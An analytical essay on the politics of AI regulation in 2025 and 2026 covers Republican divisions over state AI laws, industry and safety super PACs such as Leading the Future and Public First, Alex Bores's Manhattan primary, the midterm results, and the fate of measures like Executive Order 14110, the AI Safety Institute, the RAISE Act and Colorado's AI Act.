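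The lopsided Senate vote in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI laws from the budget bill exaggerates Republican support for those laws. A compromise had collapsed just before the vote, and even Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor, voted to remove it. House Republicans had already passed a version of the ban as part of the bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for it and later said she had not known the ban was there. But Republican senators did not defend the ban, as they could have if they had thought their voters wanted it.

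State Republicans also wrote AI rules. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports that Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed Trump's efforts to override state laws and promoted an AI "bill of rights", which failed. In Utah, the administration told Republican legislators that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill, which would have required companies to be more transparent. The White House's intervention suggests that Utah's Republicans did not already regard such rules as Democratic.

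AI safety's association with a party was strong among White House staff, partial in Congress and weak among Republican voters. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, only 40 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI policy and 42 percent were unsure, although 77 percent approved of his performance overall. When asked about their own priorities, 73 percent of Republicans chose safety and 18 percent chose innovation. But 42 percent thought Trump favored innovation, and 28 percent thought he favored safety. This difference might have forced one side to change its position if people had cared more about AI, but only 21 percent of voters placed it among their top five issues in Navigator's October survey, up from 7 percent in December 2025.

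Party cues can damage a policy without persuading voters. A few officials who see the policy as belonging to the other party can revoke an order, or kill a state bill with a letter, even when most of their own voters disagree with them. For the same reason, a policy's association with a party can weaken quickly among senior officials, as it did in the fall of 2026, when the White House adopted voluntary safety commitments with the largest AI companies.

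Democratic and Republican voters moved further apart on AI regulation in 2026 because Democrats became keener on it. Democratic candidates had a reason to encourage this. According to Weigel, Democrats won wherever they campaigned on limits to AI in the November 2025 elections, often by promising to make data centers pay more for their electricity. Annenberg's survey still found a smaller partisan gap on AI regulation than on any other issue it tested, and 24 percent of people said Kamala Harris would have handled it about the same as Trump. But the gap was already 65 points, compared with 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy. If Democrats make AI regulation one of their main causes, Republican voters may start to see it as a Democratic issue, even though Vance and Sacks had largely failed to convince them of that.

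## The industry's super PACs and the 2026 elections

Most Republican voters still wanted rules for AI, so investors who opposed such rules needed a way to influence legislators without persuading the public. The crypto industry had used super PACs to do this in 2024, and some of the same people applied the method to AI a year later. Their most expensive campaign, against Alex Bores, drew more than twice as much money to his side as they spent.

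### What the crypto industry did in 2024

Cryptocurrency companies and investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, fund Fairshake, a super PAC that opposes politicians who want strict rules for crypto. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) reports that in 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York, all of whom lost. The next year, Congress passed a major law on stablecoins (digital tokens that usually track the dollar), which CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) presents as a result of the spending.

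It is hard to show that Fairshake decided any of these races. Brown, for example, was a Democrat in a state that Trump won by 11 points. But the strategy works if other members of Congress merely suspect that the money made the difference.

Fairshake also spent money on candidates who hardly needed it. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes a "back the winners" strategy, in which crypto PACs spread small sums across races their candidates would win anyway. This rewards politicians loyal to the industry and raises the PACs' success rate, which Fairshake put at 91 percent for 2024. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group tied to the crypto exchange Coinbase, made similar choices that year. Of the 39 candidates it endorsed, 27 had at least a 90 percent chance of winning, and 32 already held the office (White, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, 2026).

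### Leading the Future and its donors

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with two leaders from opposite parties, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*. Josh Vlasto, also a spokesman for Fairshake, had worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. Zac Moffatt ran a Republican consulting firm. They called the network a "counterforce" to people who wanted to slow AI down. It would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, as well as politicians who supported such policies. It planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, and wanted one national set of rules in place of state laws.

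The network supports Democrats through one committee, Think Big, and Republicans through another, American Mission. It also funds Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the network $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each, and Gizmodo found that they each gave the same amount to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. Smaller backers included Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the AI company Perplexity, and investor Ron Conway, whom supporters of SB 1047 had suspected of lobbying for its veto.

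The network's announcements are a poor guide to how much money it had. In April 2026 it claimed that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But in June Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* put the total at a little over $75 million. Possible reasons for the gap are that another $25 million the network had announced from the Brockmans never arrived, and that Build American AI's donations do not appear in election filings. The network's spending is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group considers a violation of disclosure rules.

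Other companies concentrated on the states, where legislators had passed most of the AI laws. Meta committed $65 million to state races and, with Google, backed a $10 million committee in California, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). By August more than $20 million in AI money had reached state contests. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors before the midterms. That total includes donations from Anthropic, which funded the other side, so it overstates the money opposing safety rules.

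### How the strategy is meant to work

Leading the Future announced $100 million before it had chosen a target, which gave every legislator considering an AI bill a reason to worry. It then picked one sponsor, Bores, and promised to spend millions against him. White told Michigan Public that one junior member of Congress would be unlikely to have much effect on federal AI law. White thinks the networks mainly wanted to send other candidates a message.

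The network's ads praise or attack candidates on the issues voters care about most, such as health care or inflation, and do not try to change anyone's mind about AI, as Eth explains in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*. The aim is to give politicians a reason to side with the industry whatever their voters think of it. Before Texas's Republican primary in March, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior", as The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. The ad mentioned technology investment to "defeat China", but not AI. In Illinois that month, AI and crypto groups promised voters in Democratic primaries that their candidates would fight Trump, according to Fortune (2026). Safety groups do the same, and The Texas Tribune reports that both networks use committees with generic names and run ads that don't mention AI.

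The attack on Bores needed two kinds of ads because it had two audiences, other politicians and Democratic primary voters. An early ad criticized the RAISE Act for adding to a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", which showed other politicians why the network had chosen him. Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group that favors regulation, reads it as a warning to them. A later ad about Bores's work at Palantir, whose software immigration authorities use, ran while immigration raids dominated the news. In *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), Vlasto defends this choice: "In a Democratic primary, that's going to be a potent issue."

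Supporting friendly candidates is cheaper, and they do not have to oppose all regulation. In May the network endorsed the House Democrats Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, all of whom had said that AI needs rules, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates it had supported had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had not yet had theirs. Public First, the rival network, had supported the winner in every race but Bores's. Both records mostly show that the networks chose candidates who were already favored to win.

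A simple calculation shows why someone might spend so much on one House primary. Let q be a legislator's estimate of the chance that sponsoring a safety bill brings an attack, and d the amount by which an attack would reduce the legislator's chance of winning. The expected cost of sponsoring the bill is then

q × d.

A legislator who thinks the network will attack one sponsor in 20, and that an attack cuts the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, would expect sponsorship to lower that chance by one percentage point (0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01). That might discourage someone with only a mild interest in AI. A single campaign may also lead every legislator who watches it to raise their estimates of the probability of an attack (q) and the damage it does (d). If 200 legislators are watching, an $8 million campaign costs the network $40,000 for each of them. These figures are invented, but the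 strategy only requires legislators to make rough guesses of this kind.

The same calculation shows how the strategy can fail. If an attack brings the target enough money and attention, d falls toward zero and can even become negative, in which case sponsoring a safety bill would improve a legislator's chances.

### Public First and Anthropic's money

A campaign's counter-response is the money, allies and attention it brings to the side it attacks. The main counter-response here was Public First, which former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, set up in late 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. They planned to spend $50 million to $100 million.

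Eth had expected the AI industry to achieve "approximate political dominance" in Congress, as crypto had, but changed this forecast when Public First appeared, for three reasons. The first ads in a primary do more than later ones because they make a candidate known, so a smaller fund can cancel out much of a larger one. When rich donors support both sides, politicians have less reason to ignore their voters, most of whom want AI rules. The third reason, the only one that required Leading the Future to attack anyone, is that a fight between two large networks draws attention to AI, which helps the side the public already agrees with.

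In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the network, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines". Anthropic restricted the gift to educating the public about AI policy, so the group could not use it on elections. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because the gift could free the group's other money for elections. Between April and June, Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic committee that supported Bores, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The nonprofit does not name its donors, so outsiders cannot tell who supplied that money.

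Some of the money came from individuals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave more than $2 million in total. Some OpenAI employees also funded opposition to the network their company's president had paid for. In July a group of them announced that they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC that supports strict AI rules. One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 each to the alliance and Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported Bores, according to the Center for Political Accountability (2026).

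Like the effort it opposed, the counter-response relied on an AI company, wealthy donors and groups that hide their funding. A politician who accepted its help could be accused of serving a different set of AI interests, and a rival candidate in Manhattan made that accusation.

### The Manhattan primary

Bores ran for an open seat in New York's 12th district, a Democratic stronghold where the winner of the Democratic primary would almost certainly become the next representative. Reporters give similar but not identical figures for how much the AI groups spent.

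| Count | Against Bores | For Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | $8 million | More than $18 million, about $12 million of it from Public First |
| Rogelberg | $8 million | $19 million |
| Stan | More than $8.1 million | About $15 million from Public First alone |
| Center for Political Accountability | About $8.2 million | More than $19 million |

The Politico figures come from *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, and the others from *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a fifth count, $21.3 million for the two main networks together. A total can be lower partly because it leaves out other groups. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who favors stricter AI rules, funded a committee that spent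 nearly $2 million supporting Bores, and Dream NYC spent about $2.5 million. By any of these counts, Leading the Future spent less than the $10 million it had pledged, and Bores's side had at least roughly twice as much.

On June 23 Micah Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote. Bores came second in a field of five, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was a distant third.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the reaction to its campaign brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. The effect of that reaction is harder to prove. Bores entered the race only in October 2025, so his early polling partly reflected how few voters had heard of him. Almost any capable candidate would have gained support from $19 million in friendly advertising. In March each network gave Transformer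 a poll, and only Public First's had Bores in the lead, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. It was unclear then whether either side's ads had influenced voters.

The attack probably helped him, because much of the $19 million would not have existed without it. Bores also used the network's opposition in his campaign. He told reporters afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

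It is equally hard to show that the attack defeated Bores. Observers had expected Lasher to win, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support him. In one respect the result was worse for the industry than a Bores victory, because Lasher, unlike Bores, supported a halt to building data centers. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047 and was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it was not "crazy to argue" that Leading the Future should have supported Bores.

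In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them. As Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress pointed out, Public First had wanted to show that it could elect a champion of AI regulation, and it failed. But Lasher was another sponsor of the same law, so the safety side lost little on policy. Its larger losses were the money it spent and the chance to have a specialist in the House.

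Leading the Future's stated reason for opposing Bores also became harder to defend. CNBC reports that it attacked him largely because he had pushed for a stricter RAISE Act than the one Governor Hochul eventually accepted. The network later endorsed the final law and cited it as evidence that it did not oppose state laws in general. Legislators might conclude that they can avoid an attack by agreeing to amendments, or that the network will punish them anyway.

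### How OpenAI distanced itself

Opposition to the campaign also grew inside OpenAI. At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, to explain the company's relationship with the network, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On June 1, three weeks before the Manhattan primary, OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that no outside political group spoke for it, and that it did not direct the network or have "visibility into their operations". It also criticized astroturfing, or making a paid campaign look spontaneous. Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was behind anonymous accounts on X.

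About ten days after the statement, Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give more, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. Brockman wrote that he felt terrible that the network had become "so much of a distraction for people here". The network had told reporters in February to expect the second $25 million by the end of March.

Transformer disputes how separate OpenAI had been from the network. Lehane had advised the network's founders, and neither OpenAI nor the network denied that he had chosen Vlasto to lead it. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, wrote in a text message that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his work, and later that "the corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both say the company never gave money. Leamer may have been counting Brockman's personal donation as OpenAI's, which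 would reconcile their accounts of the funding but not of the company's influence.

Around the same time, OpenAI stopped supporting an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. Build American AI also endorsed SB 315 after the legislature had passed it. Another group that Andreessen Horowitz backs had opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act. Leading the Future's two main funders now disagreed about which state laws were acceptable.

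Carson credits Public First with OpenAI's change of position, and the Guardrails Alliance attributes Brockman's to pressure from inside and outside the company. Both groups have an interest in saying so. OpenAI had other reasons to change course, since the White House had become more interested in regulating frontier models and the company was preparing to go public. But employees complained about the network by name, and Brockman told them he felt bad about it because of the distraction. On this evidence, the network probably lost a donor because of its attack on Bores and its other tactics.

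### The retreat from contested races

Leading the Future still held $31.5 million at the end of June, after sending $10 million to each of its party committees, and Axios expected the biggest spending to come later. But the network became more cautious. A person familiar with its plans told Politico that it was unlikely to run another negative campaign like the one against Bores.

Leading the Future and Public First had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but by late October only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge's analysis of election filings and independent race ratings. As of October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still reported $34 million in cash, Bot Mutiny notes. By the end of the campaign, it had spent about $10 million on general election races, mostly in safe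 seats, and had just over $20 million left.

Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked AI and data centers. That is plausible, because the network still had tens of millions of dollars and was not holding back for lack of money. But safe seats were always part of its strategy, and money goes further in a primary, where a few thousand votes can decide who holds a safe seat for years. The industry might have spent less on contested races even if voters had liked it.

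The network's candidate lost the competitive race on which it spent the most. Its committees spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina, by Stan's count. White estimates that AI money behind her totaled nearly $4.1 million, including spending on her primary runoff. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. South Carolina had not elected a Democrat to the Senate since 1998, so the network may have thought the seat was safe.

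### The general election results

AI super PACs, including both the industry's networks and the safety groups, spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker that White runs. Citation Needed, the newsletter that publishes the tracker, explains that the total uses the spending super PACs report to federal regulators. It therefore leaves out state races and nonprofits' spending on issue campaigns. Crypto groups spent about $170 million more.

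The morning after the election, White listed twelve competitive races with a declared winner in which AI or crypto groups had spent money. AI groups had spent in nine of them.

| Race | AI groups' spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
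| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Troy Jackson (D) |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Josh Turek (D) |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Adam Hamilton (D) |
| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary, from Public First | Shomari Figures (D) |
| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her, from the Guardrails Alliance | Don Davis (D) |
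| Colorado 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First; $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in his primary, from Larsen's committee | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary, from Public First | Pete Ricketts (R) |

Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, bought an ad in Kansas warning that left-wing politicians would regulate AI for their own benefit.

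Democrats won eight of the nine races, and in Nebraska a Republican beat an independent. The Republicans backed by Public First in Alabama and by Leading the Future in South Carolina both lost. So a candidate's party explains the results better than which AI network supported them. White's summary that the crypto and AI side lost nine of the twelve races is accurate, but it combines two industries and both AI camps, so it does not show how Leading the Future performed.

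The results of Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, help separate the effect of AI from the effect of the election year. According to White, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Crypto groups spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million in spending went to losing candidates.

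Before these results, Piper had argued that Fairshake's strategy could not work for AI, because voters pay little attention to crypto but are starting to care intensely about AI. This explains Bores's rise fairly well, but not why Fairshake also did badly in close races in November, when crypto was still an obscure issue. A simpler explanation for both industries' losses is that Democrats had a strong year and won control of Congress.

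Voters' anger about data centers makes the results harder to interpret. On the same night, they rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) credits the issue with shaping several key races. In August, Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) described candidates of both parties hurrying to distance themselves from such projects. Someone who votes against a data center because of its noise or water use may have no opinion on safety tests. The industry's unpopularity made its money less useful, but that does not show voters rewarded candidates for supporting AI safety laws.

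AI was also still a minor concern for most people. Rogelberg cites a survey by the pollster David Shor's firm, which asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI had risen more than any other issue, but only to 29th place. A candidate can still attack an opponent over the source of their money, as Andrews did, even if few voters rank AI among their top concerns. Since the networks mostly support incumbents, who usually win, their victories, like their defeats, are weak evidence of voters' views on AI.

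### Whether legislators were afraid

The best evidence that the super PACs' threat once worked comes from people who opposed it. Calvin, whose organization campaigns for AI rules, told Politico that Leading the Future entered the Manhattan race as "a genuinely frightening force" that might have changed how willing politicians were to take on AI. Piper thinks Fairshake's victories in 2024 probably made many candidates very hesitant to propose crypto rules. Both judgments are plausible, but neither Calvin nor Piper names a legislator who dropped an AI bill out of fear.

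Deterrence is generally hard to measure because a legislator who decides against sponsoring a bill leaves no record, and few would admit that a donor had scared them off. Legislators who defy the industry hold press conferences, so reporters will find more examples of courage than of fear, regardless of which is more common.

Several candidates who supported AI regulation won their races. Doug Fiefia, a Republican sponsor of the Utah transparency bill that the White House opposed, criticized AI super PAC money during his campaign. He won his state Senate race in June and promised to keep working on AI. Lasher and Rutinel also won. After the June primaries, Axios concluded that challenging the industry "isn't proving politically toxic". Carson told CNBC that he had seen more AI bills and more discussion of them in Congress.

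Calvin and Carson say that the network can no longer frighten politicians, and Carson called Bores's defeat a "strategic victory" for the safety movement. Kovacevich answered that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed". Bores did lose, as Kovacevich suggests, and an ambitious state legislator could easily conclude that sponsoring a safety law makes it harder to reach Congress. Calvin and Carson also have something to gain from calling the threat empty, because it will deter fewer politicians if enough of them believe that.

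The network's behavior is better evidence, because the network benefits from seeming dangerous and acted against that interest. It spent less than it had promised against its first target and did not celebrate when he lost. Afterwards it attacked nobody else on the same scale, and it finished the year with more than $20 million in the bank. Legislators now have good reason to lower their estimate of q, and some reason to lower d, since Public First and its allies outspent the attackers by more than two to one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

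But legislators may not be able to count on the same protection. Bores received $19 million because his race was the first test and both networks wanted to win it. Kovacevich thinks another contest like it is unlikely. A bill's sponsor in a less famous race might face a $1 million attack with little help, especially in a state contest, where Meta and Google have been the largest AI donors and $1 million buys much more than it does in Manhattan.

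A rough test of whether Leading the Future's threats worked is whether legislators retreated most in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, the four states where it promised to start. New York's RAISE Act became law four months after the launch, although in a weaker form than Bores had wanted. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, after the network had spent heavily there. OpenAI's endorsement made that vote safer, so the vote doesn't show that Illinois legislators would have defied a united industry. A better test would count the legislators who sponsored AI safety bills before and after November 2025, and compare those who were planning to run for Congress with those who were not.

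## Which AI safety gains were reversed and which survived

Repeals and amendments are easier to measure than legislators' fear because they are on the public record. By December 2026 President Trump had revoked one of the four policy wins of 2023 to 2025, and his Commerce Secretary had given another a new name and purpose. The other two, both state laws, had not been repealed, and Illinois had passed a third. This section also covers the states' freedom to regulate AI, which preemption would take away, and Colorado's AI Act, which drew the heaviest federal attack although it deals with discrimination rather than catastrophic risk.

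| Measure | What happened to it | Who did it, and how | Decisive force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | Trump, by executive order, January 2025 | The 2024 election | Gone, though a voluntary scheme covers part of the same ground |
| US AI Safety Institute | New name and mandate | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, by announcement, June 2025 | The 2024 election | Operating as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
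| California SB 53 | No change since signing | None | None | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Weakened before taking effect | Governor Hochul and the legislature, by amendment, March 2026 | Industry pressure, in a bargain over the terms | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Signed July 2026, with outside audits | None | None | Law |
| States' freedom to regulate AI | Repeated attempts at preemption | Republicans in Congress; Trump, by executive order, December 2025 | Opposition from both parties stopped the bills | Largely intact |
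| Colorado AI Act | Repealed and replaced before taking effect | The legislature and Governor Jared Polis, May 2026 | Industry objections, with a federal lawsuit adding pressure | Narrower law due January 1, 2027 |

The two wins that rested on a president's authority were reversed or changed, while the state statutes lasted. This doesn't show that advocates should always seek a statute, because California and New York kept Democratic governors throughout, and neither statute has yet been tested under a hostile new governor.

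### The revocation of the 2023 order

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, in an order that also canceled dozens of President Biden's other actions. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which told officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked order. Mondaq's *The Federal AI Preemption Push* presents Executive Order 14179 as the first step in a policy that led to the December 2025 order against state AI laws.

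By then agencies had done much of what Biden had asked. On the order's first anniversary, his White House reported that they had completed more than 100 actions on schedule. Most were one-time tasks, such as publishing guidance on the risks of generative AI, and revoking the order could not undo them.

The requirement that the largest developers report to the government was easier to reverse. By January 2024, the Commerce Department had begun using the Defense Production Act to demand safety test results. In September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized it when Biden left office. A final rule would probably have taken longer to undo.

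The election decided whether Biden's executive order on AI would survive. Trump revoked it along with dozens of orders unrelated to AI, and Kamala Harris, Biden's vice president, would almost certainly have kept it. Organized opponents had helped make the order a target, since the Republican platform promised to repeal it. Their influence may have mattered more after the revocation, when Trump could have issued a narrower order about weapons and cyberattacks but did not for about sixteen months.

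### The AI Safety Institute's new mandate

The institute was renamed but kept its most important job, testing major new AI models before release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it early access to their models, and it tested models from both companies that year. Its prospects looked poor after the change of government. Its director left in February 2025, and in March Wired reported that a new agreement for the institute's research partners had dropped references to AI safety and fairness and asked them to reduce "ideological bias".

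On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He wanted the center to support American companies, evaluate foreign models and resist burdensome regulation abroad. But he also told it to sign voluntary agreements with developers and test whether their models could help with cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons, the part of the old mandate that mattered most for catastrophic risk.

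The institute is a partial counterexample to Leicht's doubts about renaming safety, perhaps because the administration chose the new name itself. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, have since proposed a bill that would make the center permanent by writing it into law as the main federal authority on AI standards, according to a Washington Legal Foundation commentary by the lawyer Andy Jung (WLF 2026). Until such a bill passes, a future Commerce Secretary can change the center as easily as Lutnick did.

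### Attempts to override state laws

In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress offered the states very little in exchange for their AI laws. The *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that Brad Carson leads, compares the two versions of the proposed freeze on those laws. The House version would have barred states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. The Senate Commerce Committee's version would have withheld federal broadband subsidies from states that regulated AI. Reconciliation, the procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, allows only provisions that affect federal money, and the committee tied the freeze to subsidies to get around that limit.

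The Senate removed the freeze on enforcing state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the freeze failed because of how its sponsors had drafted it to fit budget rules, and that many senators still favored preemption. Consistent with this, Republican leaders tried again within five months, as Quinlan (2025) reported that November in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Congress left the preemption language out of that year's defense bill.

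Later proposals offered much more in return.

| Proposal | What states would lose | What the federal government would require | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill freeze, summer 2025 | Most AI laws for ten years, or broadband money | Nothing | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Defense bill, late 2025 | Enforcement of AI laws | No agreed text | Congress left it out |
| Great American AI Act, House draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Published safety frameworks; fines of up to $1 million a day | Drew opposition; its main authors turned to a narrower bill |
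| FRONTIER Act, House bill, July 2026 | Separate state standards for frontier developers | Audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk | A sponsor was still revising it in November |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | A duty to prevent catastrophe; government power to block a release | No published text by mid-September |

The House draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) would have preserved state laws on how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". State attorneys general would have enforced the federal version. The draft would have covered developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, the same cutoff as SB 53's main duties.

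For an AI safety advocate, this is a much harder choice than the 2025 freeze. A federal law would bind developers everywhere and could survive a change of government in California or New York. But it would stop states from going further, as Illinois was about to do on audits. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the floor for state laws into a ceiling. AI capabilities change every few months, so three years is a long time to bar states from acting, even if the federal standard is good when it passes.

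Obernolte, Trahan and a second Republican, Scott Franklin, then backed the FRONTIER Act. The bill would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19 but not yet the full text, according to Targeted News Service.

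The Senate changed more sharply. By September 2026, Ted Cruz, the main sponsor of the 2025 freeze, was negotiating with Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill to let the government stop companies from releasing dangerous models, with a right of appeal to a federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarizes a Reuters report, based on anonymous sources, that the negotiators still disagreed about who would run the safety tests. SB 1047 would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, and opponents had called it extreme. Two years later the Senate's Republican leader was considering a similar power, although he wanted to override state laws in exchange.

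Congress passed none of these bills before the midterms, and any it does not pass by early January will expire with the old Congress. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, writes for the libertarian Cato Institute that members of the new Congress want much stricter regulation, but that Trump can veto it. Democrats can refuse a bill that overrides state laws and offers little in return. The advantage that helped business defeat the consumer agency in 1978 now helps the states, because their laws stand if Congress passes nothing. Preemption could still pass as a clause in a spending or defense bill that neither side wants to block, a route its supporters tried twice in 2025.

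### The December 2025 order and the lawsuits

After the second failure in Congress, Trump turned to the executive branch. His December order instructed the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states. It also instructed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026, and states on the list would lose some federal broadband money. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* notes that the order does not itself override any state law, which only Congress, a court or an agency acting under an existing statute can do.

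The order was slow to take effect. The Justice Department set up its task force on January 9, but by late June Commerce had not published its list, according to WLF. Without the list, the Federal Communications Commission could not start work on a national disclosure standard. The Federal Trade Commission was also more than two months late with a statement explaining which state laws federal consumer law overrides.

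S&P Global Market Intelligence reports that two Republican representatives, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, asked Commerce in February to include Colorado's AI Act and the RAISE Act, an AI safety law, in the list. According to *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a report for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the White House also cited the two together as examples of "woke" state laws when it published proposals for federal legislation in March. The RAISE Act requires nothing about race, sex or diversity, so grouping it with Colorado's law is a clear case of partisan coding.

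The administration went to court against Colorado's 2024 law, which required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination in areas such as mortgages, college admissions and hiring. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that this was the only state AI law the December order named. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join on April 24. The department argued that Colorado was violating the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by making companies prevent unintentional disparities while exempting efforts to increase diversity.

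WLF counts this as the task force's first victory because enforcement stopped within days, but no judge had ruled on whether the law was constitutional. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes an agreement under which Colorado would not enforce the law against xAI until the state had written its rules and the court had decided on an injunction. On May 14 Governor Polis signed a new law that replaced the regulation of "high-risk" systems with disclosure requirements and consumer rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

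The lawsuit probably sped up the repeal more than it caused it. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* attributes the new law to several years of negotiation in which technology companies warned that they would avoid the state. Polis had his own doubts. He had publicly supported the ten-year federal freeze, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, while Colorado's attorney general was one of 40 attorneys general who opposed it. This is the ledger's best example of organized opposition getting a law repealed without the help of an election in the state.

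In July the administration published another proposal aimed at state AI laws, singling out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). In August the Justice Department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images of people (Raw Story, 2026, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*).

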